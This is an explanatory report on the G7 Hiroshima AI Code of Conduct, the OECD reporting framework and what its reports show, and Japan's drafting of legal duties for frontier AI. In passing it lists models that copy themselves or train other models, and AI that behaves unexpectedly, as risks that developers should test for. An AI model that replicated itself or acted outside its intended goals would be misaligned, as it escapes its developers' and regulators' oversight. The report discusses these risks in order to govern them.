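# The G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct: voluntary rules or binding regulation

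## What the G7 agreed and what the Code asks of developers

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code) is a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations that build the most capable AI systems. It creates no legal duties. The Group of Seven (G7), an informal club of large rich democracies, published it on 30 October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), the G7's work on rules for advanced AI. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report publicly how they apply the Code by answering a questionnaire (the Reporting Framework) that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs.

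Governments disagree about how much a voluntary code can achieve. Japan, which chaired the G7 in 2023, has been the main defender of voluntary rules, though in autumn 2026 it began to draft legal duties for providers of the most capable AI. The European Union instead passed a binding law, the EU AI Act.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the Friends Group

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its summits. The group has no founding treaty, legislature or court. Its leaders can agree on what they would like companies to do, but each depends on domestic law to require it. The OECD is a treaty organisation of mostly rich countries, with a permanent staff in Paris that collects data and drafts common standards, including its 2019 AI principles. It cannot legislate for companies either. When it addresses them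 directly, as in its guidelines for multinational enterprises, it normally does not intend to create legal obligations, as Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Concept of Legalization*, a study of how international rules differ in legal force. A legal duty on a company has to come from a national legislature or, in the EU, from the Union's own lawmakers.

The process started at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT made generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content on request) a matter for heads of government. On 30 October the leaders published the Code and the Guiding Principles, a shorter text with the same 11 headings but less detail under them. In the G7 leaders' statement (2023), issued the same day, they called on developers to commit to applying the Code and told their ministers to complete a wider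 package by the end of the year.

The ministers endorsed that package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, on 1 December 2023. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) lists its four parts: an OECD report on the opportunities and risks of generative AI, the Guiding Principles, the Code, and joint projects on topics such as labelling AI-made content. The Code still addressed only developers, but the G7 had widened the principles. Its *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* covers everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and adds a twelfth principle on digital literacy and responsible use.

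Seven months is quick for an agreement among seven governments and the EU. The Government of Japan (2024) acknowledges that the drafters kept both texts somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could accept them. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, thought it a great achievement that the Code was as specific as it was.

Japan then sought supporters outside the G7. On 2 May 2024 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Friends Group, and Fortune (2024) reported that some 49 countries and regions had joined. By March 2026 it had 66 members, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026). The group's action plan (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework of countries that support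 the "spirit" of the process. The plan consists largely of workshops, training courses and studies that compare the Hiroshima texts with members' own rules. Membership shows diplomatic goodwill more than adoption, because a government that joins takes on no duty to make its companies follow the Code.

### The 11 actions

Under Action 1, the longest of the Code's actions, developers should look for and reduce risks throughout a system's life, especially before release. They should combine their own tests with independent outside ones. The G7 mentions red-teaming as one method, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. Developers should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, and document datasets and decisions well enough for someone to trace them later.

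The G7 names seven kinds of risk for developers to attend to in these tests:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including help that lowers the barrier for non-state actors
- offensive cyber capabilities, with the reservation that the same capabilities can serve defence and may be appropriate to include
- dangers to health and safety, for example from a system that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
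- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias, discrimination and violations of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

This list was fairly far-sighted for 2023, and it was unusual for heads of government to endorse one that included self-replication. But the Code sets no threshold, such as a given degree of help with a pathogen, at which a developer should hold a model back. The closest it comes is in the preamble, where the G7 calls it "not acceptable" to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but does not specify how substantial the risks must be.

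Action 2 applies once a system is on the market. Developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, keep records of what people report to them, and fix what they can. The G7 encourages them to consider paying outsiders who find flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.

Actions 3 and 4 cover openness. Under action 3, developers should publish a report on every significant new release, covering what the system can and cannot do, which uses suit it, how they tested it and what the red-teaming found. Under action 4, they should share information with one another, and with governments, researchers and the public, about security risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get round safeguards. However, they should share with public authorities "as appropriate", and intellectual property rights stay protected. The Code therefore sets no fixed time for a company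 to tell a government about a dangerous capability it discovers in its own model.

Actions 5 and 6 deal with the company itself. Under Action 5, developers should set risk management policies, publish them, keep them up to date and train staff to follow them. Action 6 covers security, especially that of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Because anyone who copies the weights has the model, developers should store them in a secure environment with limited access and run a programme to detect insider threats.

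Action 7 asks developers to label AI-generated content, "where technically feasible", with watermarks or similar techniques. The label should identify the service or model that produced the content but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools that let people check whether a given text or picture came from the developer's system.

Under action 8, developers should give priority to research on safety and social risks. Under action 9, they should give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education, which concerns what companies build more than how safely they build it. Action 10 encourages work on international technical standards. Action 11, the last, covers training data quality, personal information and copyright.

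### "Voluntary guidance", and for how long

The G7 calls the Code "voluntary guidance" in the preamble, and most of the wording is consistent with that. The Code usually tells organisations what they "should" do, often adding "as appropriate" or "where feasible", and in places uses the weaker "are encouraged to". For example, organisations "should" secure model weights but are only encouraged to respect copyright, although copyright was already among the most contested commercial questions in AI. The "must" in the preamble applies to states and their existing obligations under international human rights law. The Code uses "should" for organisations even where they already have a legal duty, as in the final line of action 11, which covers compliance with the applicable law.

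A few sentences sound firmer. In action 1, organisations "commit" to attend to the listed risks, and a later passage refers to organisations "making these commitments". This wording is odd for a document without signatories, and it probably comes from the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies a few months earlier. Some phrases in action 3 also appear in those commitments, such as the one on limitations that affect a system's "domains of appropriate use".

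Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and eight more signed in September, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024). The G7 set up no comparable procedure for the Code, though some in Brussels seem to have expected one. In the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called on developers to "sign" the Code, and the Commission promised to announce the first signatories soon. In February 2024, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies had not acceded to the Code because they already had commitments at national level. So when the Code came out, there was no list of companies that had promised to follow it, and critics could not accuse a particular developer of breaking its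 promise.

The Code gives governments as much discretion as companies. Its preamble lets jurisdictions take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that this is the general pattern in AI diplomacy, where many parties join the discussion but states keep control over how they negotiate and carry out soft commitments.

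In the clause that matters most for the later dispute, the G7 calls on organisations to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Supporters of binding law can cite the word "while" to argue that the Code fills a gap until legislation arrives. There is evidence that some of the people involved saw it that way. Věra Jourová, then a senior member of the European Commission, said in October 2023 that a code would act as a bridge until regulation was in place, as Foo (2023) reported for Reuters.

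Defenders of voluntary rules can point to the rest of the sentence, which sets no deadline. The phrase "governance and regulatory approaches" is also broad enough that guidelines or technical standards could count as more detailed governance without any statute. And the Code is a "living document" that the G7 undertook to review, so the more detailed approach might be a later version of the Code.

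Two national texts suggest that the loose wording mattered. The White House commitments were to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and Canada's voluntary code of September 2023 set out measures for firms to apply "in advance of binding regulation" under a named bill. Both governments had named regulation as the end point at home, but the joint G7 text is vaguer, probably because the members could not all agree to anything more specific. On the wording alone, supporters of binding law are right that the G7 did not present the Code as the final step, though nobody promised a law, as their opponents point out.

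### How soft is the Code?

In debates about AI, people usually call a rule soft law if it states expected conduct without creating a legal duty or a legal penalty. Hard law, or binding rules, creates legal duties that a public authority or a court can enforce. By that test the Code is soft law. Abbott and colleagues make finer distinctions by dividing legal force into obligation (how far a text legally binds those it addresses), precision (how clearly it defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant ranks high on all three because it is legally binding, its requirement is clear, and courts and agencies apply it. The scheme mainly concerns agreements between states, whereas the Code is a text by governments about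 companies, but the same three dimensions can be applied to it without much difficulty.

Action 3 is a good test because it is among the easier items to check from outside. Suppose a developer releases a new flagship model with a two-page report that contains some benchmark scores and a one-sentence statement that red-teaming took place, but nothing about bias or privacy. Would that breach Action 3?

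The Code creates no legal obligation, so a developer that doesn't follow it isn't in breach of one. Abbott and colleagues rank the signs of obligation from unconditional duties at the top to an explicit denial of any intent to be bound at the bottom. Recommendations and guidelines are one step above the bottom, and the Code's "voluntary guidance" belongs with them.

Precision is harder to score. Action 3 calls for reports with "meaningful information" on all "new significant releases" and lists their contents: evaluations, limitations, effects on society and red-teaming results. The two-page report looks thin against that list. But the list opens with "for example", and the drafters defined neither "meaningful" nor "significant", so the developer could answer most complaints. Publishing nothing would clearly depart from the Code, though the developer could still argue that the release was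 a minor update.

Bommasani and colleagues listed 100 items that a developer might disclose about a model and counted how many each of six government policies covered. The Code matched 12, none of which concerned the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. That was more than the White House commitments (7) or Canada's code (9). It was also more than the 2023 US executive order on AI (5), which was mandatory, so a binding text can ask for less than a voluntary one. However, the count measures breadth, and the policies as a group did poorly on precision. They did not specify how exactly developers should report figures or by what standards they should present evaluations. A fair score for action 3 is low to middling.

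Anyone can say that a developer has breached the Code, but no one's finding has legal effect, and the Code provides no body to hear complaints. The developer judges for itself whether its two pages are meaningful. According to Abbott and colleagues, when international courts and agencies are weak, the actors that vague norms are supposed to govern normally end up interpreting those norms themselves. The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, and the Reporting Framework later fulfilled that promise. It moves the Code slightly up the delegation scale, towards what Abbott and colleagues call "monitoring and publicity", but still leaves it far below any power to decide a case.

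Low marks on this scale describe legal form, which Abbott and colleagues distinguish from effect. In their example, a sign telling people to drive slowly may slow traffic more than a 55-mph limit if drivers would have gone 50 anyway. Similarly, a developer that takes "meaningful information" seriously might publish more than a short statutory checklist would require. Nonbinding texts can also lead to binding ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was an aspirational document, and binding covenants followed.

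Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe several ways the Code could acquire legal weight even without such a successor. Companies can write it into private contracts, and legislators can copy or cite it in statutes. It can also count in liability cases, where a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care might compare the developer's testing with what action 1 recommends.

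## How companies report to the OECD and what the reports show

When the G7 published the Code, it could not tell whether any developer followed it. Its digital ministers met in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 and promised tools for monitoring how organisations apply the Code. In an annex to their declaration, the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)* (2024), they said they wanted the tools to foster accountability and help them "understand the impact and effectiveness" of the Code. The resulting Reporting Framework lets outsiders hold a company to what it reports, but it reveals little about the Code's effect, because nobody measures what companies did before and after the Code.

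The OECD drafted the questionnaire with a task force of 17 organisations. According to the OECD, they included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and a few outsiders such as SaferAI, a French non-profit. The companies that would later answer the questions therefore helped to shape them. Between 9 July and 6 September 2024, 20 organisations from 10 countries tested the draft. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and auditing firms among them. The OECD then began shortening the text, cutting overlap with other reporting schemes and building an online form. The Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025.

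### From questionnaire to publication

A company can report only if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Japan qualifies, but many countries that support the Hiroshima process do not. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, counts 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations cannot take part, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

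In the first version of the form, the company had 39 questions to answer. They fell into seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- publishing information about AI systems
- company governance and the handling of incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- research on safety and social risks
- uses of AI that serve human and global interests

The OECD wanted companies to explain their methods and structures as well as answer yes or no, and it set no page limit. A company could write about a single model, its practices as a whole, or both, and it chose how technical to be. Before submitting, it had to attest that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge.

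According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good. The OECD publishes the report in full under the company's name and invites the company to file a new one every year. The company may also appear, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website. The OECD states that this listing neither endorses the company's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code.

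The only sanction is removal from the brand page, which the OECD may impose if a company goes more than a year without reporting, gives inaccurate information, or acts inconsistently with its own report. The OECD does not check the answers, so someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would usually have to discover any discrepancy.

The OECD published the first 19 reports around the end of April 2025. Its *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the reporters, along with large Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Amazon followed in October, and the total had reached 24 by late November. Infosys, an Indian IT company, became the 25th reporter at the end of December, and no more had been added as of May 2026.

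Meta and Mistral had both sat on the task force, but neither filed a report in that first round. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, didn't file one either. Nine of the first 24 reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, which are all G7 members.

### What researchers found in the first reports

Three teams have studied the first round. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, summarised 20 reports for the OECD. A Japanese team, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, seven Japanese and four American. The interviewees, most of whom had written their company's report, spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity. In June 2025 the team discussed its findings with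 most of them, along with officials and academics, at the University of Tokyo.

The study by Bogen and colleagues is the broadest of the three. They read all 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked at AI companies or civil society groups. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent any wider population. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness elsewhere is presumably lower, since people who answer a survey about AI governance tend to follow the subject. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had filed reports, though the study is critical enough that the donations probably had little influence on it.

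The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* (2025) gives the most favourable account of what the reports contain. Many organisations reported adversarial testing, and companies with highly capable models reported capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. The Code contains no such thresholds, so on this point these companies went further than the G7 had asked. Little of this can be credited to the Code, however, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such thresholds in their own safety policies by the end of 2023.

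The OECD found that most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar techniques for labelling AI-made content, and few had adopted them. This is a fairly clear sign that action 7 of the Code had not yet changed general practice. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), an article for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that companies stressed EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the good conduct in these voluntary reports may therefore result more from binding law than from the Code.

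The reports differ so much in kind that it is hard to go much beyond these general patterns. Bogen and colleagues found that they ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with documentation of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote chiefly as developers and six chiefly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). A customer comparing two suppliers may find that one report describes an ethics committee and the other describes model testing.

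Some companies were unsure what to report, not simply evasive. Several people told Ema and colleagues that they could not tell whether the OECD wanted information about a model or about the company, or how much detail to give. Others valued the vagueness because a loose definition of "advanced AI systems" let in firms that work with small language models or adapt other developers' models. The OECD had to balance comparable reports against wide participation, and in the first version it strongly favoured participation.

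The thin evidence in the reports is a more serious problem than their variety. According to Bogen and colleagues, most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark results or other measurements. One developer might pay forty specialists to attack a model for two months, while another asks a few employees to try it for an afternoon. Both could truthfully report that they conduct red-teaming before release, and without figures a reader could not tell them apart.

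The answers tended to lack detail, partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" and companies answered only that. On privacy, for instance, they reported having policies but gave little detail on how they keep personal data out of training sets or stop a model from revealing what users have typed in.

Some of the largest developers had the staff to write detailed answers but referred readers to documents they had already published. A third of all reports used links extensively. Citing a good document is reasonable, but the company can later edit or delete the linked page, and then nobody can reconstruct from the OECD's website what it reported in a given year. Bogen and colleagues suspect that close public scrutiny sometimes led companies to disclose less detail, because they preferred to manage their transparency through their own publications.

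At the Tokyo meeting, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for scoring the reports and a sample ranking, and several participants objected strongly. They worried that a crude score would discourage companies from reporting or lead them to tailor their reports to the score. The researchers largely agreed. They recommended that readers treat a report as a "credit for transparency efforts" and that any external audits take place under a separate scheme.

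The objection is self-interested, since it came from people whose work the researchers proposed to score, but it has some merit. A company that dislikes its rank can stop reporting without penalty. However, Bogen and colleagues point out that if outsiders can't distinguish strong practices from weak ones, a company with strong practices gains little reputation from reporting them. One of Ema and colleagues' interviewees thought that recognition from shareholders and institutional investors would be a powerful incentive. But investors would want to compare companies, which the participants in Tokyo resisted. As long as reporting is voluntary, the OECD can't easily resolve this conflict.

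Companies named mostly internal benefits. Many interviewees told Ema and colleagues that preparing the report had made departments talk to one another and settle who was responsible for what. Bogen and colleagues found that reporting could help companies identify gaps and consolidate scattered policies. Companies that sell to other businesses also used their reports to reassure clients. How much a company learned probably depended on where it started. Some interviewees mainly rearranged already public information, while others had to collect new material, and several Japanese firms found it hard to explain the exercise to their own departments. These gains are believable, particularly for firms new to AI governance, but the evidence for them comes from the people who prepared the reports. None of the three studies tested whether a company's systems became safer.

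### Version 2.0 and who has used it

The OECD launched a revised framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It now has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, so a firm that only uses AI no longer has to explain why it has nothing to report about training data. Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text. The form also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. According to the OECD (2026), the simpler format should help small and medium-sized firms in particular. In its instructions for the pilot of the new version, the OECD estimated that the form would take about three to four hours to complete. That is too little time to produce new test data, so the answers will mostly reflect what a company has already documented.

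Answering the new questions may not be a great burden for companies active in Europe. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the questions with the EU AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Ségerie and Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) that 80% of the questions touch on matters the EU rules also cover, so companies can reuse material they have prepared for those rules.

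More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to file a report under version 2.0. They included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Meta. By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 35 new reports, only about 20 of them from organisations that had pledged. Anthropic had filed without pledging, and Amazon and Mistral had not yet filed.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026 (to 30 November) |
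|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Counting Google, 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026. That is a decent rate for a voluntary scheme in its second year, though the other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than twelve months without an update. Ten of the 35 new reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had produced none the year before. A government that promotes the framework can evidently persuade organisations to report. But most of the French newcomers use or sell AI applications, and their reports do little to make up for the lack of reports from Meta and xAI. No Chinese developer has reported either.

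The OECD originally set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for reports to be included in its next review, which is not out yet. *Inside AI risk management*, a post by OECD staff from 23 November 2026, gives a new cut-off of 15 January 2027 and some early observations from 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September.

A second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), contains the first real figures from the new format. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other software it connects to. This matters because the same model can do far more damage with access to a company's payment system than without it. Researchers would have struggled to get these counts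 from the 2025 essays, so the tick-boxes have already made the reports more useful, though the answers remain unverified.

### Risks without measures, measures without risks

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the most pointed criticism of version 2.0. They collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and checked which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none. Seventy-one reported at least one measure against AI risks but rarely connected a measure to a particular risk.

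Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the new questionnaire is better than the old one. It is more structured, and one question invites organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But the OECD still does not ask which AI risks an organisation is exposed to, or which measure addresses which risk, so a company could complete the form without naming any risk it faces.

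A bank that uses a language model to screen loan applications could truthfully report that it has a risk committee, tests its systems before use and keeps a log of incidents. A reader would still not know whether the bank had considered that the model might treat some groups of applicants unfairly, or whether any of its tests checked for this. If the OECD had asked for a table listing risks in one column and measures in the next, the omission would be obvious. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires something similar. Companies that follow it must list every control in a catalogue and justify including it or leaving it out.

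This criticism seems right, and the problem would be easy to fix. It probably matters less for Anthropic or OpenAI, which discuss particular dangers at length in their own publications, than for the banks, retailers and small software firms that the OECD now hopes to attract. Saeri and colleagues' figures show what large companies choose to write when nobody asks them to match measures to risks. Even among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The figures don't show how companies answer version 2.0, since nearly all the documents were gathered before its launch, and the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange at the time.

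Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting with the early days of climate reporting, when companies chose what to disclose and in what format. Common templates came next, and then legal duties. They cite research on the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to publish the figures. This is encouraging evidence for disclosure, but those companies were legally required to report a measured quantity, while the Hiroshima reports so far are voluntary and don't track a comparable measure.

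## Why Japan chose voluntary rules and is now drafting legal duties

Japan's government defended voluntary rules for AI for about three years before it began to draft legal duties. It argued that AI changes too fast for statutes, that countries with different legal systems can share only a flexible text, that companies will join a scheme that places little burden on them if customers and peers reward them for it, and that existing laws already deal with most harms. In autumn 2026 a government working group dropped the argument about companies joining voluntarily for the most capable AI, but kept most of the others.

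### The case for soft law

A ministry can revise a guideline within months, whereas a statute's definitions stay fixed until the legislature amends them. This difference matters more when nobody can predict how AI will develop, as the AI project team of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (2024) argued. Its *AI White Paper 2024* doubted that anyone could accurately forecast even the following year, and recommended building on voluntary action, with soft law and the minimum necessary hard law. The team also had commercial reasons, as the paper's subtitle set the goal of making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country.

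However, the pace of AI is mainly an argument against detailed statutes. The Diet, Japan's parliament, could pass a broad duty and leave the technical thresholds to a ministry, which could update them as often as it updates guidelines. And if nobody can predict what next year's models will do, the government has more reason to want the power to demand information about them. The argument still has some force, because Japan started to review its AI law only 17 months after the Diet passed it, and new duties are still unlikely to apply before 2027.

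The argument from legal diversity is that the G7 governments, with their different legal systems, could agree on the Code only because each may apply it in its own way. The *Draft Proposal on Legal Governance for Responsible AI* (Tonomura, Okada et al., 2024), written by a group of lawyers working with the ruling party, describes the Hiroshima process as letting each country choose how to give the guidelines effect. Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that most companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries, so compatible rules there would spare them from proving the same thing several times.

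The diversity of legal systems explains why the G7 couldn't have agreed on a common statute, but it doesn't settle what any member should require at home. The EU endorsed the Code and also passed a binding law, without contradiction. Habuka and Socol de la Osa accept that the two are compatible, and want national legislators to draw on the Code when they write new regulation. A Japanese minister can therefore defend the Code by pointing to the diversity of legal systems, but would need a different argument to defend a Japanese law without penalties.

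A voluntary scheme also needs companies to want to join, so the OECD simplified its questionnaire to make joining easier. Besides responding to pressure from contracts and liability, companies may follow the Code to prepare for regulation they expect later, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest in *Shaping Global AI Governance*, an earlier version of their article published by the Washington think tank CSIS. This is plausible, but it complicates the case for soft law, because a government that rules out legislation will lose some of the compliance that came from expecting it.

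The bigger problem is that the companies a government most needs to hear from may have the least reason to join. A firm that sells software to banks cares what its clients think of its risk management, but a developer with a vast consumer audience can ignore the scheme with little consequence, because few of its users will ever open an OECD report. Meta and xAI have never filed one.

Finally, much of what can go wrong with AI is already illegal or regulated. The AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI legislation (2025) relied on this in their interim report, which recommended combining common guidelines, such as the Hiroshima principles, with existing laws on particular fields. This reasoning is convincing for everyday uses. Medical device rules cover a hospital's diagnostic software, and a shop that leaks customer data is responsible under privacy law whether or not it used AI.

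The case for relying on industry-specific laws is less convincing for general-purpose models. Suppose a chatbot explains to a criminal how to break into a power company's network. Criminal law covers the intruder, but no industry-specific law requires the chatbot's provider to make it refuse. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Review of the AI Act* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that a member of the 2026 working group similarly objected that industry laws apply close to the point of use and leave the development and testing of models unregulated.

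### The AI Promotion Act

Japan considered a stricter law first. Tonomura and colleagues wrote their draft in February 2024 because they saw Europe, the United States and China moving to regulate frontier models, the most capable models of the day, and asked whether Japan should do the same. Habuka and Socol de la Osa mention that a ruling-party proposal that month called for a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI", aimed at advanced foundation models with a significant effect on society.

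In their interim report of February 2025, the council and its study group proposed a lighter approach, in which the state would write guidelines in line with the Hiroshima process, businesses would cooperate, and officials would investigate problems and give advice. They also told the government to keep studying legislation for future risks.

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, explains on its page about the Act that Japan lagged in developing and using AI while many of its citizens worried about the risks. Much of the Act organises the government. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of all ministers and led by the prime minister, and requires a national AI plan. Article 13 provides for guidelines, which the Cabinet Office describes in its outline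 as a way to encourage voluntary effort by businesses and the public. The guidelines build on international norms, so they bring the Hiroshima texts into domestic policy, though still as advice.

Two articles concern companies directly, and neither carries a penalty. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are asked to cooperate with national and local policy. Under Article 16, the state collects information on AI development and use, analyses cases where improper AI use has infringed people's rights or interests, and responds with "guidance, advice, the provision of information and other necessary measures".

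An official who suspected that a provider had ignored a dangerous flaw could ask for its test results, but the provider could decline. The official could then advise the provider to reconsider. It's also doubtful that the official could demand anything before harm had occurred, because Article 16 refers to infringements that have already happened.

The government was still relying on cooperation in June 2026, when it published a draft revision of its national AI plan, only about six months after the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the draft warned of cyberattacks that exploit AI, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in mind. In response, the draft proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers.

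### The working group and the company hearings

The Act's supplementary provisions require the government to review how the Act works as circumstances change and to take any necessary measures. On that basis, the Cabinet Office set up a seven-member working group chaired by George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. The other members include a computer scientist, the head of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. Tonomura, Okada and Naoto Ikegai, who helped write the 2024 draft, are also members, so the group was already familiar with the idea of a law for frontier models.

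At the first meeting, on 28 October 2026, members were critical of Article 16. The published summary, which doesn't name speakers, records one view that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not others, and that it may be time to require some disclosures by law. Some members also warned against going too far, because companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a law covered them, and domestic firms would bear most of the burden if Japan couldn't enforce its rules abroad.

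Six companies gave evidence on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. Sakana AI's and OpenAI's submissions remain confidential. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Outline of the AI Act Review* (2026) summarises what three of the other four companies asked for.

Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It said that reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months would be suitable legal duties. It also wanted several countries to accept the same evaluation and the same report, and proposed that a company's Hiroshima report count towards its legal reporting duties.

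That proposal would give the Reporting Framework its first legal function and remove much of the duplication that defenders of soft law worry about. But the reports are unverified and contain few measurements, so Japan would have to require more than the current form does or accept weak evidence of compliance. Anthropic also has an interest in such duties, because it already publishes material of this kind and would probably find them easier to meet than a competitor that publishes little.

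Google advised against a "rigid" approach to frontier AI and opposed duties that apply before a company offers a system to the public. If Japan introduced incident reporting, Google wanted it to match existing rules on cyber incidents and cover only cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. That limit would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would exclude near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn about a danger. Google also wanted the same safety standards for every provider, regardless of size, nationality or whether it releases its model weights.

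SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds Japanese language models, was mostly concerned about fairness between domestic and foreign firms. It argued that if the rules didn't apply to services run from abroad, the companies taking precautions in Japan would bear the cost alone. It also asked the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets.

### From the outline to a draft bill

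On the day of the hearings, the group's secretariat also presented a first sketch of the law. The sketch separated AI systems above a certain level of performance from all other systems, and certain specified risks from all other risks. The secretariat saw a strong need for hard law in only one of the four resulting combinations, the specified risks of high-performance AI. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three.

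The group circulated a fuller outline on 18 November. The specified risks are that someone misuses AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that the AI behaves unexpectedly, seriously disrupting society.

| | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Working group's outline (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Businesses asked to cooperate with policy | Legal duty for providers of highly capable AI |
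| Information | Voluntary answers to government inquiries | Duty to report serious harm and to answer official requests |
| Government powers | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then orders |
| Penalties | None | For breaching reporting duties or orders |

The group calls its penalties "indirect". Suppose a provider skips its tests for misuse, and its model then helps criminals break into a hospital's records. The provider would have failed in its safety duty, but the government couldn't punish it for that alone. Officials would ask for information, recommend better safeguards and, if the provider ignored them, order it to act. The provider would face a penalty only if it withheld the information or defied the order. It is less clear whether the provider could be penalized for not reporting the break-in. The group's list of provisions includes penalties for breaching reporting duties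 in general, but its explanation mentions only companies that don't respond to official requests or recommendations.

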